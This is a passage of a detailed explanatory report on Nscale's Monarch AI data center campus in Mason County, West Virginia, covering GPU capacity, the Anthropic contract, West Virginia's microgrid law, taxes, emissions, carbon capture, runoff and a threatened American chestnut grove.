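*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allows 5 megawatts for each unit of 1,152 GPUs, although the GPU racks themselves would draw only 3.6 megawatts. If the 5 megawatts includes cooling, as seems likely, 1.8 gigawatts would support about 415,000 GPUs, which is within 4% of Aker's estimate.

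The count changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Basis | Power per GPU | GPUs in 460 MW | GPUs in 1.35 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's full unit | 4.3 kW | 106,000 | 311,000 |
| NVIDIA's rack at full power | 3.2 kW | 146,000 | 428,000 |
| Aker's estimate | 3.1 kW | 147,000 | 430,000 |
| NVIDIA's power-saving design | 2.5 kW | 184,000 | 540,000 |

Rack power ratings also vary. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kilowatts, which would reduce the total for 1.35 gigawatts to 405,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's DSX plans go up to 330 kilowatts per cabinet, which would reduce it to about 295,000. The 330-kilowatt figure may include a margin for unusual peaks or later equipment, since Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts.

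### Fitting more GPUs into the same power

Racks rarely all need full power at once, but engineers traditionally reserve the maximum for each one, so much of the supply goes unused. NVIDIA's power-saving design, MaxLPS, moves this unused power to racks that need it, limits the power of individual GPUs and saves electricity on cooling. NVIDIA estimates that these measures together could let a site support 400 GPUs per megawatt, up to 40% more than with conventional planning.

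NVIDIA has tested part of the idea on Vera Rubin racks running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model. It cut the power reserved for each rack from 136 kilowatts to 101 without reducing the model's output, enough to fit 35% more racks within the same power supply. Both figures are far below the rack's maximum of 227 kilowatts because inference (answering users' questions) doesn't use full power. Training uses more power than inference, and NVIDIA says a site that does a lot of it may have to start with fewer racks and add others later.

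The gain therefore depends on what Anthropic does at Monarch, which it has not announced. If Nscale could install 184,000 GPUs in the first building instead of 147,000, and the contract price stayed the same, Anthropic would pay about $4.60 per GPU-hour instead of the $5.80 estimated earlier. Nscale would have to buy 37,000 more GPUs without earning more, so it would have little reason to install them unless the contract rewarded it.

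Neither company has published the number of GPUs in the contract, but Nscale's filings set a rough upper limit. In November, Nscale counted about 461,000 GPUs active or under contract across all its sites, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Microsoft's announced orders account for about 288,000 of these, or 265,000 without Loughton. That leaves between 173,000 and 196,000 for Anthropic and every other customer. An order of 147,000 would fit easily, but 184,000 would fit only if Nscale had already dropped Loughton from its count and had few other customers.

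### How large is the campus by comparison?

As of September 2026, the largest operating AI data center was Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Monarch's planned 1.35 gigawatts would be about 1.4 times that. Anthropic's building, the only part of Monarch with a signed customer, would have about half the capacity of Colossus 2.

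Other companies will probably have opened larger sites by late 2027, so Monarch may never be the largest. It would still be a big step for Nscale, which had about 50,000 GPUs running in November, according to ServerNews. Anthropic's building alone would hold nearly three times as many.

In March, Nscale called Monarch "a global flagship deployment" of Vera Rubin. The label was reasonable given the size of the plan. The Microsoft letter covered almost 16 times as many GPUs as the 27,500 at a Vera Rubin site NVIDIA is working on in Japan. It fits less well now that Microsoft has left and two of the three buildings have no signed customer.

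The Next Web reported that Nscale also described Monarch as the first large-scale commercial rollout of the Vera Rubin DSX design. Nscale's own plans make it doubtful that Monarch will be the first large Vera Rubin site of any kind. On the same day as the letter, Nscale (2026) announced that it would bring more than 100,000 GPUs to Europe, including Vera Rubin systems in 2027. It expected to be "the first provider outside of Microsoft itself" to install them, which implies that Microsoft would have them earlier. Nscale's expansion at Narvik, with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs, is also due in 2027.

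The claim might still hold for the complete DSX design, which covers the building, power and cooling as well as the racks, but only if Monarch opens before all its rivals. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA called Monarch "one of the largest AI factories in the world", not the first. It also said that another data center company, Switch, was using the Rubin DSX specifications.

### If newer chips are on sale by opening day

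NVIDIA's 2025 roadmap had Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version of Rubin, due in the second half of 2027, when Monarch's first building is also supposed to open. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin Ultra racks would draw up to 600 kilowatts.

Nscale could not easily switch the first building to the new racks. Its agreements with Anthropic specify Vera Rubin, and 600 kilowatts is nearly twice the highest cabinet rating in the DSX plans. The building could power only about 770 of the new racks, which would leave more than half its rack positions empty. The positions in use would need heavier cables and larger cooling pipes. Redesigning the building would take time, and a late delivery might let Anthropic leave.

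Nscale could still design the other two buildings around newer racks, as the Microsoft letter would have allowed. On 29 September Anthropic exercised a right to seek capacity in the second building, which gave the companies 60 days to negotiate. If they sign a contract for it, Anthropic gets a similar right to the third.

Anthropic would bear most of the cost of having older chips in the first building, because its contract is take-or-pay. The contract runs until about late 2033, when the Vera Rubin design will be around seven years old.

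Old GPUs can keep earning money for years, especially on simpler work, but a site with limited power has a particular reason to replace them. Suppose a later generation produced three times as much per megawatt and the price of that output had fallen by half. Each megawatt would then earn 50% more with the new chips than it did with the old ones before the price fell. Nscale would have to weigh that gain against the tens of billions of dollars it would cost to refill the building.

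## Why West Virginia, and what does its microgrid law allow?

Mason County has gas, land and a river, but so do other parts of Appalachia. The Monarch site also came with a state certificate that allows the site's owner to generate electricity and sell it to other companies on the site without becoming a regulated utility. State law also exempts the project from county zoning and noise rules.

The main law is House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act of 2025. The state senate passed it 32 to 1, and Governor Patrick Morrisey signed it in Point Pleasant, near the Monarch site, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Turning Mountains into Microgrids*.

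### What a microgrid district may do

Customers in West Virginia cannot choose their electricity supplier, as Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers* explains. Each area has one utility, and the state's Public Service Commission sets its rates. A company can usually generate power for its own use, but the commission may treat it as a utility if it sells power to others. This could affect a campus owner that leases buildings to tenants or supplies other industrial customers.

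Inside a certified microgrid district, the generator can set its own prices and build its plant without the commission's approval. Its customers cannot take complaints about service to the commission. West Virginia Code's *Certified Microgrid Development Program* attaches several conditions:

- The district can cover at most 2,250 acres and has to be nearly contiguous.
- At least 90% of the electricity must stay in the district. The generator can sell the rest only on the wholesale market, where utilities and traders buy power.
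- The generator cannot use its power to lure a utility's existing customers into the district.

The size limit probably explains why Nscale describes Monarch as "up to 2,250 acres". Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* gives 2,380 acres, so about 130 acres may lie outside the district. The limit also complicates the plan for 8 gigawatts, because if Nscale needed more land, it would have to apply for a second district rather than enlarge the first.

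### How the state certifies a project

West Virginia has one certificate for the power system and another for the data center. The microgrid certificate takes four steps:

1. The applicant spends 120 days trying to buy power from the local utility. Plants of at least 300 megawatts are exempt, as are those that will not connect to the utility, so most large data centers can skip this step.
2. The applicant sends the state's secretary of commerce a "letter of intent", which is an application and has nothing to do with letters like Microsoft's. It covers the site, cost, financing, schedule, types of generator and expected demand.
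3. The secretary checks that the district would have a significant economic benefit and is necessary to attract at least two businesses. State of West Virginia's *Certified Microgrid Development Program (CMDP)* adds that data centers must use more than 70% of the power. The statute requires this only of districts beyond the first two, but the state already has two.
4. The secretary decides, and the decision is final. The microgrid section does not require a public hearing or the county's consent.

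The data center certificate has different requirements. A project in Berkeley County qualified with more than 90 megawatts of expected demand and with engineering, environmental and water plans, according to the West Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Morrisey Announces $4 Billion Private Investment*. The Department of Commerce and its Data Economy Office review applications. Applicants must disclose any unreasonable burden on nearby homes, schools and historic sites and explain how they would reduce it, according to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Responsible Data Center Development Plan* (2026).

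The state keeps the microgrid application and everything submitted with it confidential, so neighbors cannot check whether the developer has the money to finish the project or how much power it expects to generate. Outsiders know about Monarch's 864 engines mainly because air permit applications are public.

Another section of the West Virginia Code bars counties and cities from enforcing local laws on the creation or regulation of certified projects, even where a city has "home rule" powers to write its own ordinances. Coyne (2026) reports in *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va* that the ban covers zoning, noise and public health rules. Certified projects still have to pay municipal taxes and fees and follow state and federal environmental law.

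### What "first state-certified AI microgrid" means

The site's certificate is older than both AIPCorp and House Bill 2014. In August 2023, when the plan was to make hydrogen there, Expansion Solutions carried an announcement describing the site as one of the state's two "high impact industrial business districts," a category created by a 2022 law that required renewable power. The state had therefore certified the site by then, though the exact date is unclear. House Bill 2014 renamed these districts microgrid districts and let them keep their certificates.

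Nscale's phrase therefore means that a state official had approved the site for a private power system. The state had not tested a working microgrid, because Monarch had none. The state had approved the district for a hydrogen project with data centers attached, so House Speaker Roger Hanshaw's description of a grid put together "specifically for Artificial Intelligence", quoted in Adams's *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands*, is misleading. Monarch may still have been the first such district with AI as its main purpose, though the state program is small.

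Monarch's data center certificate was announced much later, on 3 September 2026, after the Berkeley County project had already received one.

The early microgrid certificate helps Nscale because House Bill 2014 exempts districts certified by 1 January 2024 from several of its newer requirements, including the confidential application. It also exempts them from a ban on two kinds of tax deal for power plants. These are payments in lieu of taxes, which are negotiated sums that replace ordinary property tax, and tax increment financing, which uses a project's extra property tax to fund development costs. Nscale could therefore still seek either deal for its engines, unless another part of the law prevents it.

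### Who gets the property tax?

Counties normally assess property in West Virginia, and nearly all the tax goes to local governments and schools. Owners of certified data centers instead file their returns with the state's Board of Public Works, according to The Intelligencer's *Site Certification Rules Released for West Virginia’s New Data Center/Microgrid Law* (2025). A formula then divides the tax revenue.

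Suppose Monarch's taxable value were $1 billion and the tax rate were $2 per $100 of value. Both figures are illustrative. Nscale would owe $20 million a year:

| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State fund for cutting personal income tax | 50% | $10 million |
| Mason County | 30% | $6 million |
| All 55 counties, by population | 10% | $2 million |
| State economic grant fund | 5% | $1 million |
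| State fund for the electric grid | 5% | $1 million |

Mason County has about 1.4% of the state's population, so its share of the $2 million would be only about $28,000. That would bring its total to just over $6 million, compared with close to $20 million under the usual arrangement.

The formula may not cover all of the property tax. The Intelligencer describes it in one sentence as dividing the tax on "tangible personal property", meaning machines and other movable equipment, and in another as dividing all property tax from these projects. If the formula leaves out land and buildings, Mason County would receive somewhat more, but most of Monarch's value would be in its machines.

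How the state values those machines could matter more than the split. West Virginia taxes property on 60% of its appraised value. If $50 billion of machines were appraised at full value, they would produce $600 million in tax at the same rate, and Mason County's 30% would be $180 million. But West Virginia already values servers in some high-technology businesses at no more than 5% of their original cost. At 5%, the same machines would produce $30 million, and the county would get $9 million. House Bill 2014 gives certified data centers their own special valuation, so Mason County cannot assume that a huge investment will bring in a lot of tax.

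### Would other electricity customers pay?

A large data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. The utility may build lines and substations for it and recover some of the cost from everyone, or the extra demand may push up wholesale prices across the region. A campus with no grid connection does neither, so Nscale's promise to protect local customers is credible as long as Monarch stays off the grid. But staying off the grid also means Monarch can't lower other customers' bills by paying a share of the grid's fixed costs, as a large customer that pays its full share can.

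House Bill 2014 protects utility customers from bearing any of the costs of facilities that supply a microgrid district. Older districts are exempt from some rules but not this one, so it covers Monarch.

If Nscale later connected to the grid to sell power, the exports could slightly lower wholesale prices. The 10% limit would allow it to sell an average of about 200 megawatts while the campus used 1.8 gigawatts. Nscale would have to generate the exported power with its spare engines.

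A line built to export power can also bring it in, which creates a risk for other customers. If an interruption in the gas supply stopped the engines, Nscale might want hundreds of megawatts at once, and the utility would need spare plants and lines to supply them. The Public Service Commission could charge Nscale for that backup, but if it set the price too low, other customers would pay the difference. New districts can ask the commission to set backup terms within 90 days. It is unclear whether Monarch could do so, because the early certificate also exempts it from that part of the law.

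Gas customers have less protection than electricity customers, because the law's ban on shifting costs covers only electricity. Monarch alone would probably have little effect on regional gas prices, since it would burn about 1% of what Appalachian wells produce. But Morrisey wants to raise the state's generating capacity from 16 gigawatts to 50 by 2050. If engines like Monarch's supplied all the growth and ran at full output, they would burn about 6.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly a fifth of Appalachian production. That could raise prices, especially where pipelines are full.

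The $250 million Prosperity Line poses a more local risk to Hope Gas's other customers, including households. If Monarch closed early or used less gas than planned, the utility might ask regulators to let it recover some of the pipeline's cost from them. Whether it could do so depends on its contract with Nscale and on the regulators' decision.

### What else the site offered

The gas pipelines that could serve the site lie near the Marcellus and Utica shale fields, according to Cleanview. This is an advantage for a plant that needs gas around the clock. Flat land is scarce in West Virginia, and Fidelis had already assembled rights to most or all of the land it needed.

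The Ohio River, which Cleanview lists as the source of cooling water, matters less than it would for an older design because Monarch's dry coolers should need much less water than evaporative cooling. Fiber routes probably mattered less too. Every AI campus needs fast connections, but a few extra milliseconds of delay make little difference to a training run or to a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. The Intelligencer counts only seven data centers in West Virginia, compared with more than 650 in Virginia, so Nscale was clearly not joining an established network hub.

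In August 2023 the state's Economic Development Authority also approved up to $62.5 million in forgivable loans for the hydrogen project, Adams reports. Forgiveness of the first $25 million depended partly on drilling wells for carbon storage, so the loans may have been of little use to Nscale.

Adams (2026) reports in *Morrisey announces Google data center* that Google bought land in neighboring Putnam County for a data center that will use Appalachian Power's network. Google chose the public grid despite the wait for a connection, which suggests that private power was not the only way to build in this part of the state.

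### The case for the law and the objections

*Governor Morrisey Announces More Than $81 Billion in New Investment*, from the West Virginia Governor's Office, puts Monarch's first phase at $69.2 billion, with about 4,375 construction jobs and 645 permanent ones. That is roughly $107 million per permanent job. Most of the money would be spent on servers made elsewhere, so the investment figure overstates what West Virginia businesses and workers would receive.

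The Department of Commerce also presents the law as a safeguard. It argues that before House Bill 2014, more than 50 of the 55 counties had no way to approve, deny or regulate a very large data center, and that the state can now turn down bad projects. The argument has some force, because counties without zoning gave up little authority that they were using. But the microgrid section does not forbid uncertified data centers, so a developer who is refused certification may still be able to build without the law's privileges. The law also stops counties from writing rules for certified projects later, when they know more about the effects.

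Rick Handley, president of the Mason County Commission, supports data centers and appreciates Nscale's job training and community contributions. But *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* (Johnson, 2026) reports his complaint that developers can put as many as they want in the county and "we can't do anything."

Other counties are testing what they can still do under the state law. In September, after Google announced its plans, Putnam County's commissioners passed a resolution saying they expect data centers to pay for their utilities, protect water, and limit light and noise. Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* that Jordan Charbonneau, whose land lies on a proposed route for Monarch's gas pipeline, welcomed the resolution but doubted that it would mean much under that law.

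Legislators had several chances to change this in 2026, mostly while they debated the certification rules:

- The Department of Commerce received more than 900 public comments on its draft. A legislative committee made some changes but voted down a transparency measure, according to Coyne, in *WV lawmakers approve changes to microgrid, data center rules*.
- In February the House of Delegates rejected amendments on local control and water protection, as Coyne (2026), in *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*, recounts.
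- On 13 March the House gave the rules final approval by 82 votes to 15, according to West Virginia House of Delegates' *Authorizing the Department of Commerce to promulgate a legislative rule* (2026). They became law on 30 March, two weeks after Nscale's announcements.

Senator Joey Garcia, a Democrat, also sponsored a bill on local control, according to NCEL's *S.B.658* (2026). In early June, some lawmakers argued that data centers posed less risk than some residents feared and that the state should take advantage of developers' interest, as GovTech's *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (2026) reports. Later that month, Democrats called for changes to the law, according to News and Sentinel's *Electric Mayhem* (2026). The ban on local regulation was still in the code in August.

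Morrisey answered the criticism on 11 August with a plan for a Data Center Advisory Council. The council would include local governments and conservation groups, and would recommend standards for noise and for how far data centers should be from homes. The Department of Commerce would have to consider the recommendations but could reject them. Unless the state makes them binding, they won't replace the powers that counties have lost.

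### Project Tamarack and the other sites

On 3 September Morrisey announced a second large data center for Mason County, about 20 miles north of Monarch. Starwood Digital Ventures, part of a Florida real estate group, plans to spend $12 billion on the project, which it calls Project Tamarack. According to Coyne, the state had been talking to Starwood during the previous six months. The public first heard of the project when the governor announced that it already had its certificate, so residents had no chance to comment before the decision.

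| Project | County | Planned investment | Power | State approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, first phase | Mason | $69.2 billion | own gas plant, about 2 GW | microgrid and data center certificates |
| Project Tamarack | Mason | $12 billion | public grid, 2.16 GW | data center certificate |
| Penzance | Berkeley | $4 billion | more than 90 MW | data center certificate |
| Google | Putnam | "multibillion" | public grid | High Impact Development Project |

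Tamarack's investment looks small for a project of its size, at about $5.6 million per megawatt. That is roughly half the low end of the construction costs EnergyTech cites, and far below Monarch's figure, which must include servers. Starwood may be counting only the first stage, or leaving its tenants to pay for much of the equipment. The state may also have reported the wrong power figure, since 2.16 gigawatts is exactly the planned output of Monarch's engines.

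If the figure is right, Tamarack would make the state's promise to electricity customers much harder to keep than Monarch would. Its demand would equal more than an eighth of West Virginia's current generating capacity, and all of that power would come from the public grid. Morrisey says Starwood will pay for the infrastructure, but the extra demand could still raise wholesale prices.

The legal protection is also weaker, because the ban on shifting costs to utility customers applies to facilities that supply microgrid districts, and Morrisey announced only a data center certificate for Tamarack. For such projects, the state's August plan requires developers, as a condition of certification, to follow the principles of President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which they secure new power for their sites and pay for the grid equipment they need. Prices may rise little if Starwood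 brings enough new generation into service before its computers start. If the computers start first, households and businesses across the region could pay more, even though Starwood would have paid for every line and substation built for it.

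## What would the campus do to air, water and its neighbours?

Each year, the first phase of Monarch would emit about 8 million short tons (2,000 pounds each) of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as a large coal plant, and hundreds of tons of formaldehyde and other toxic gases. It should need little water for cooling. The best-documented harm to neighbors so far is muddy water that ran off the building site onto their properties in July 2026.

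### The air permit

Monarch Cloud Campus LLC, an Nscale subsidiary, applied for its air permit on 20 April 2026. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, which has "grave concerns" about the gas plant, described the procedure to Ross. The state's Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) first checks that the application is complete, then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit. The public has 30 days to comment on the draft. The US Environmental Protection Agency also takes part.

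By 1 December WVDEP had finished a preliminary review and found that the plant could meet air-quality requirements, according to Meadows. In WVDEP's slides about another gas plant, the preliminary review, draft permit and comment period are one stage, so Monarch has probably reached that stage or is close to it. It does not seem to have a final permit, because WVDEP removes issued permits from its list of open applications and Monarch was still on the list in late November.

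Opponents therefore have nothing to appeal yet. If the state issues the permit, they can appeal to its Air Quality Board, as three groups did in 2025 over a gas plant for the Ridgeline data center in Tucker County. In its *Notice of Appeal* (2025), the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy argues that the regulator decided improperly about "critical information" relevant to the gas plant's permit. In an article in the Sierra Club's *DATA CENTERS IN THE MOUNTAIN STATE* (2026), the club's state chapter also complains that West Virginia accepts heavily redacted air permits.

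Meadows cites a WVDEP estimate that Monarch could release about 619 short tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including about 299 tons of formaldehyde, which irritates the airways and can cause cancer. That is enough for the department to class it as a major source. Federal law sets the thresholds for a major source at 10 tons a year of any one such pollutant or 25 tons of all of them combined, so Monarch would emit about 30 times the first threshold and 25 times the second.

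These totals assume that the pollution controls work well. Without catalysts, 864 engines of this type running all year would emit about 4,300 tons of formaldehyde at the standard federal emission rate. The catalysts would have to remove about 93% of it to reach the 299 tons the state expects. If they removed only 90%, the plant would emit about 430 tons, over 40% more. Catalysts wear out, so emissions will depend heavily on how often Nscale tests and replaces them.

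The engines' power also allows a rough estimate of their emissions of the other main pollutants. The estimates below use typical emission rates for engines with modern catalysts and assume that all 864 run at full power all year. They are not the permit limits.

| Pollutant | Assumed rate | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.07 grams per horsepower-hour | about 2,100 short tons |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.15 grams per horsepower-hour | about 4,400 short tons |
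| Fine particles | 0.01 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel | about 800 short tons |

Nitrogen oxides help form smog and fine particles. Monarch is almost certainly a major source of them too, because its engines would have to emit at about an eighth of the assumed rate to stay below 250 tons a year, the usual federal threshold for a major new source.

The state must review a major new source of air pollution more closely than a minor one. A major source must use the best available controls, and its developer must model how the exhaust would affect the surrounding air. Ridgeline applied as a minor source. According to WVDEP's slides on that project, a minor-source review does not address greenhouse gases or require an analysis of the combined effect of nearby polluters.

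### Estimating the carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is easier to estimate than the other pollutants because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide and the catalysts do not remove it.

1. At peak demand, the campus would burn about 355 million cubic feet of gas a day.
2. Each million cubic feet produces about 61 short tons of carbon dioxide, which comes to roughly 21,500 tons a day.
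3. Over a year, that is about 7.9 million tons.

Demand would fall below its peak in cold weather, when the dry coolers need less electricity. Emissions would be about 6.3 million tons a year if demand averaged 80% of the peak, and about 9.4 million if every engine ran at full output all year. An 8-gigawatt campus with the same design would emit about 29 million tons a year at peak demand.

Lean-burn engines like these also commonly release 1% to 3% of their methane unburned, and ordinary catalysts remove little of it. At 2%, Monarch would release about 55,000 tons of methane a year. Over a century, methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so this would be equivalent to about 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add to this.

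### The Sierra Club's ranking

In November 2026 the Sierra Club's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* listed Monarch among the 12 highest-emitting data center projects in the United States that plan to burn gas on site. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) summarized the Sierra Club's finding that the campus would likely be a major source of pollution if the project goes ahead as planned.

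The ranking covers climate emissions. The Sierra Club used its modified version of a database from the Environmental Integrity Project, another environmental group, and took the top 12 projects' emissions from permit applications. Together those projects would have more than 45 gigawatts of gas generation and emit up to nearly 180 million short tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 4 million tons per gigawatt, or 8.6 million for a plant of Monarch's size. The estimate from fuel is about 10% higher for engines at full output, so the Sierra Club's arithmetic looks sound.

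A ranking by total emissions mostly measures size, so a big plant with efficient engines will rank above a small, dirty one. The Sierra Club notes that Monarch's application covers only 2.1 of a proposed 8 gigawatts, so the campus could rise in the ranking if Nscale built all 8.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that developers will build what they have proposed. The Sierra Club describes the 12 projects as "permitted" to emit their totals, but Monarch does not yet have its permit. The group also warns that data centers could help push emissions from US power generation back to their 2011 level by 2030. That forecast includes 331 million tons from other data centers with on-site gas plants, and developers often cancel or shrink such projects. Part of the forecast also assumes that data centers will use 40% of the power from new gas plants built for utilities.

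Meadows objects that the Sierra Club uses potential emissions for a campus that is not yet operating, and argues that actual emissions will depend on how the plant runs. He is right that the potential is a maximum, but Monarch's actual emissions should be fairly close to it. Ordinary power plants often sit idle or run at part load, while an AI campus has expensive chips to keep running around the clock. Even at 80% of peak demand, Monarch would emit two-thirds of its theoretical maximum. The state also has to decide on the permit before the engines start, so waiting for operating data would defeat the permit's purpose.

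Meadows doesn't fully answer the Sierra Club's case either. He cites the state's totals for formaldehyde and other hazardous pollutants, while the ranking concerns carbon dioxide.

Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied that Monarch's maximum emissions are in line with those of existing power plants and in some cases lower. That comparison is fair for carbon dioxide. A coal plant the size of Mason County's 1.3-gigawatt Mountaineer plant emits about 8 million tons a year if it runs at 70% of capacity, and Monarch would produce considerably more electricity for about the same emissions. But Mountaineer would keep running, so Monarch would add to the county's emissions. The comparison is less fair for formaldehyde, because coal plants emit little of it.

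Preservati also argues that jobs and a stronger economy would improve health in a state with high rates of obesity, heart disease and drug overdoses. Higher incomes tend to go with better health, but the people who get the jobs may not be those who live closest to the exhaust. The argument also does not address whether the plant could be cleaner.

Meadows supports data centers, but he asks the state to specify how it will verify and enforce the limits. That is probably the most useful request in the exchange, because the formaldehyde total depends so much on the catalysts.

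### Can Nscale store the carbon underground?

Nscale hopes to offset the plant's emissions with underground carbon storage. It would need equipment to separate the carbon dioxide from the engines' exhaust, a pipeline to carry it and wells to inject it. Measured AI's list of the equipment in the air permit application includes no capture equipment.

Mason County does have a permitted capture project, but it would burn biomass, such as wood, instead of gas. WVDEP approved its air permit in November 2025 despite heavy opposition (Tony, 2025, *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition*). The permit holder, MGS CNP 1, LLC, has links to the plans for nearby data centers. Its name begins with the initials of the Mountaineer GigaSystem, the hydrogen project Fidelis once planned for the Monarch site. The company's *R13 Air Permit Application* (2025) classes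 the plant as a minor source.

Burning biomass and burying the carbon dioxide can offset emissions elsewhere if new plants grow to replace those burned. But this project is too small to offset much of Monarch's emissions. According to WVDEP's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet*, the project's boiler would burn 940 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. If it ran all year on wood, it would produce about 850,000 short tons of carbon dioxide. Capturing 90% of that would offset roughly a tenth of the 7.9 million tons from Monarch's first phase. The project would also need a well permit, separate from the air permit.

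Fidelis had a storage affiliate, Fidelis-Capio Sequestration. Its president, Pete Hollis, presented the Mason County campus to state legislators, according to 1619 Education. Nscale took on Fidelis's staff when it bought AIPCorp, so it may have gained some storage expertise, but it did not announce that it was buying the affiliate.

Capturing carbon from the engines themselves would be much harder than capturing it from one boiler:

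- Each engine would produce only about 9,000 tons a year. Nscale would have to build ducts to bring the exhaust of many engines together, without creating enough back pressure to hurt their performance.
- The exhaust of a lean-burn gas engine is only about 5% or 6% carbon dioxide, less than half the concentration in a coal plant's. The capture equipment has to handle more gas for every ton it collects.
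- Capturing 90% would mean handling about 7 million tons a year. Petra Nova in Texas, one of the largest capture plants ever built at a power station, was designed for about 1.5 million.
- Compressing that much carbon dioxide for injection would take around 70 megawatts of electricity, and the fans and pumps would need more.

Separating the carbon dioxide takes a lot of heat, and the engines' hot exhaust could supply much of it. But Nscale would still have to design, permit and build a capture system several times the size of Petra Nova. It could not plausibly do so by late 2027, so the first phase will almost certainly start without carbon capture.

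### Water for cooling, and mud from the site

Evaporative cooling would use about 13 million gallons of water a day at full computing load. Monarch's dry coolers would avoid nearly all of that, but the campus would still need water to fill and top up the coolers' pipes, and for cleaning, fire protection and staff use.

The Ohio River, listed as the campus's water source, normally carries tens of billions of gallons a day past the county, so even evaporative cooling would take only a tiny share of its flow. The campus's discharges could matter more than its water use, since cooling loops usually contain chemicals that prevent corrosion and freezing.

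Rain has caused more trouble than cooling. A storm on 11 July 2026 overwhelmed the sediment controls on the southern edge of the construction site, and muddy water ran onto neighboring residential properties. Inspectors found more faults elsewhere. In one area, work had begun before the required sediment controls were in place. Three days after the storm, WVDEP (2026) announced an enforcement order requiring the company to:

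- repair and strengthen the controls that had failed
- add more where they were needed
- stop disturbing the ground in the area without controls until inspectors had verified that it met the permit

The company told the department it was working with homeowners to clean up and repair the damage at no cost to them. WVDEP's announcement mentions no fine but leaves open further enforcement if inspectors find more violations.

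An inch of rain on 1,100 acres, the area in the air permit application, is about 30 million gallons. Bare soil absorbs less of it than a field or forest and washes away more easily, so the risk will remain until the ground is planted or paved. The July flood is also a poor sign for the much harder job of running 864 engines within their limits, because Nscale had a permit with clear rules and started work in one part of the site without following them.

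### Dust, noise and heat

Ross reports that people in the subdivision next to the site complained about dust from the early ground work. The noise will come later, and Nscale has promised to shield nearby homes with earth banks and trees and to take other measures inside the buildings.

864 equally loud engines heard from the same distance are about 29 decibels louder than one, which most people would perceive as seven or eight times as loud. Neighbors would mainly hear the closest engines, because Nscale would spread them across the site. Earth banks block high-pitched sounds fairly well but block less of a large engine's low rumble, and a few rows of trees block very little noise. Good exhaust silencers and engine enclosures would help more. State law prevents the county from setting its own noise limit for the campus.

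The Sierra Club's state chapter also warns that data centers can raise air temperatures up to six miles away. Monarch would release an unusual amount of heat, because nearly all the energy in its fuel would end up as warm air, either at the engines or at the computers' coolers. At peak demand, it would release about 4.5 gigawatts of heat, or about 1,000 watts per square meter if spread over the site's 1,100 acres. That is similar to strong midday sunshine, but it would continue through the night. Wind and rising air would dilute the heat quickly. People living beside the site might notice the warmth on a still evening, but it would take measurements or modeling to establish an effect several miles away.

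### The chestnut grove

A few surviving American chestnuts stand on the Monarch site, at the former Clements State Nursery. As many as four billion American chestnuts once grew from Maine to Mississippi. A fungal blight that a forester noticed in New York in 1904 nearly wiped them out within 40 years, Cole recounts. Surviving trees are valuable to people trying to breed resistant ones.

The nursery kept 15 to 20 trees that showed promising resistance. The state stopped running the nursery in 2021, citing a lack of funds. Mark Double, a past president of the state chapter of the American Chestnut Foundation, told Cole that the blight has infected all the remaining trees but that most have survived for 35 years. The chapter has harvested their nuts for more than a decade. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026), a summary of Cole's article.

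In October 2026, social media posts claimed that bulldozers were lined up and that the grove could be destroyed after 1 November. A representative of Goldberry Grove, a local orchard that had spread the claim, declined to give Cole an on-the-record source for the date. Nscale says it never planned to bulldoze or cut down the trees. Other early claims were also unreliable. Barrientos's *One of America's Last Chestnut Groves Is About to Be Destroyed* described a grove of 200 trees and reported that the project denied the site was on its land. According to Cole, the grove is much smaller, covering a little over an acre, and is inside the planned campus.

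The trees are still in danger. *Morrisey issues statement about tree preservation in Mason County* (Jenkins, 2026) reported on 10 October that Governor Morrisey recognized the importance of the chestnuts and the chinquapins, a smaller relative. The governor's office plans to have the chestnuts moved in late 2027, but a forest pathologist told the television station WCHS that the move would kill them within two to five years. Large trees lose much of their root system when crews dig them up, and these are already sick.

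Nscale's denial that it meant to fell the trees may be true, but if the pathologist is also right, moving them would only delay their death. *Data Center Threatens Rare American Chestnut Orchard In W.Va* (Douglas, 2026) said the project was set to remove the stand, and *Editor's Notes* (News and Sentinel, 2026) assumed that the trees cannot stay where they are.

Nscale could try to design the campus around the trees. The grove takes up about 0.05% of the planned 2,250 acres, though the trees would also need undisturbed soil and drainage around them. If that proved impossible, breeders could graft cuttings onto young trees before the move, which would preserve each tree's exact genes, whereas its nuts carry only half of them. Breeders would have at least one winter, the usual season for collecting cuttings, before the late-2027 date.

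The campaign continued after the supposed deadline. On 21 November, EcoPortal's *Ambientalistas se oponen a la construcción de un centro de datos* (2026) reported that the group Toxin Free USA was demanding a halt to plans to build on the nursery land.

### Jobs and local opinion

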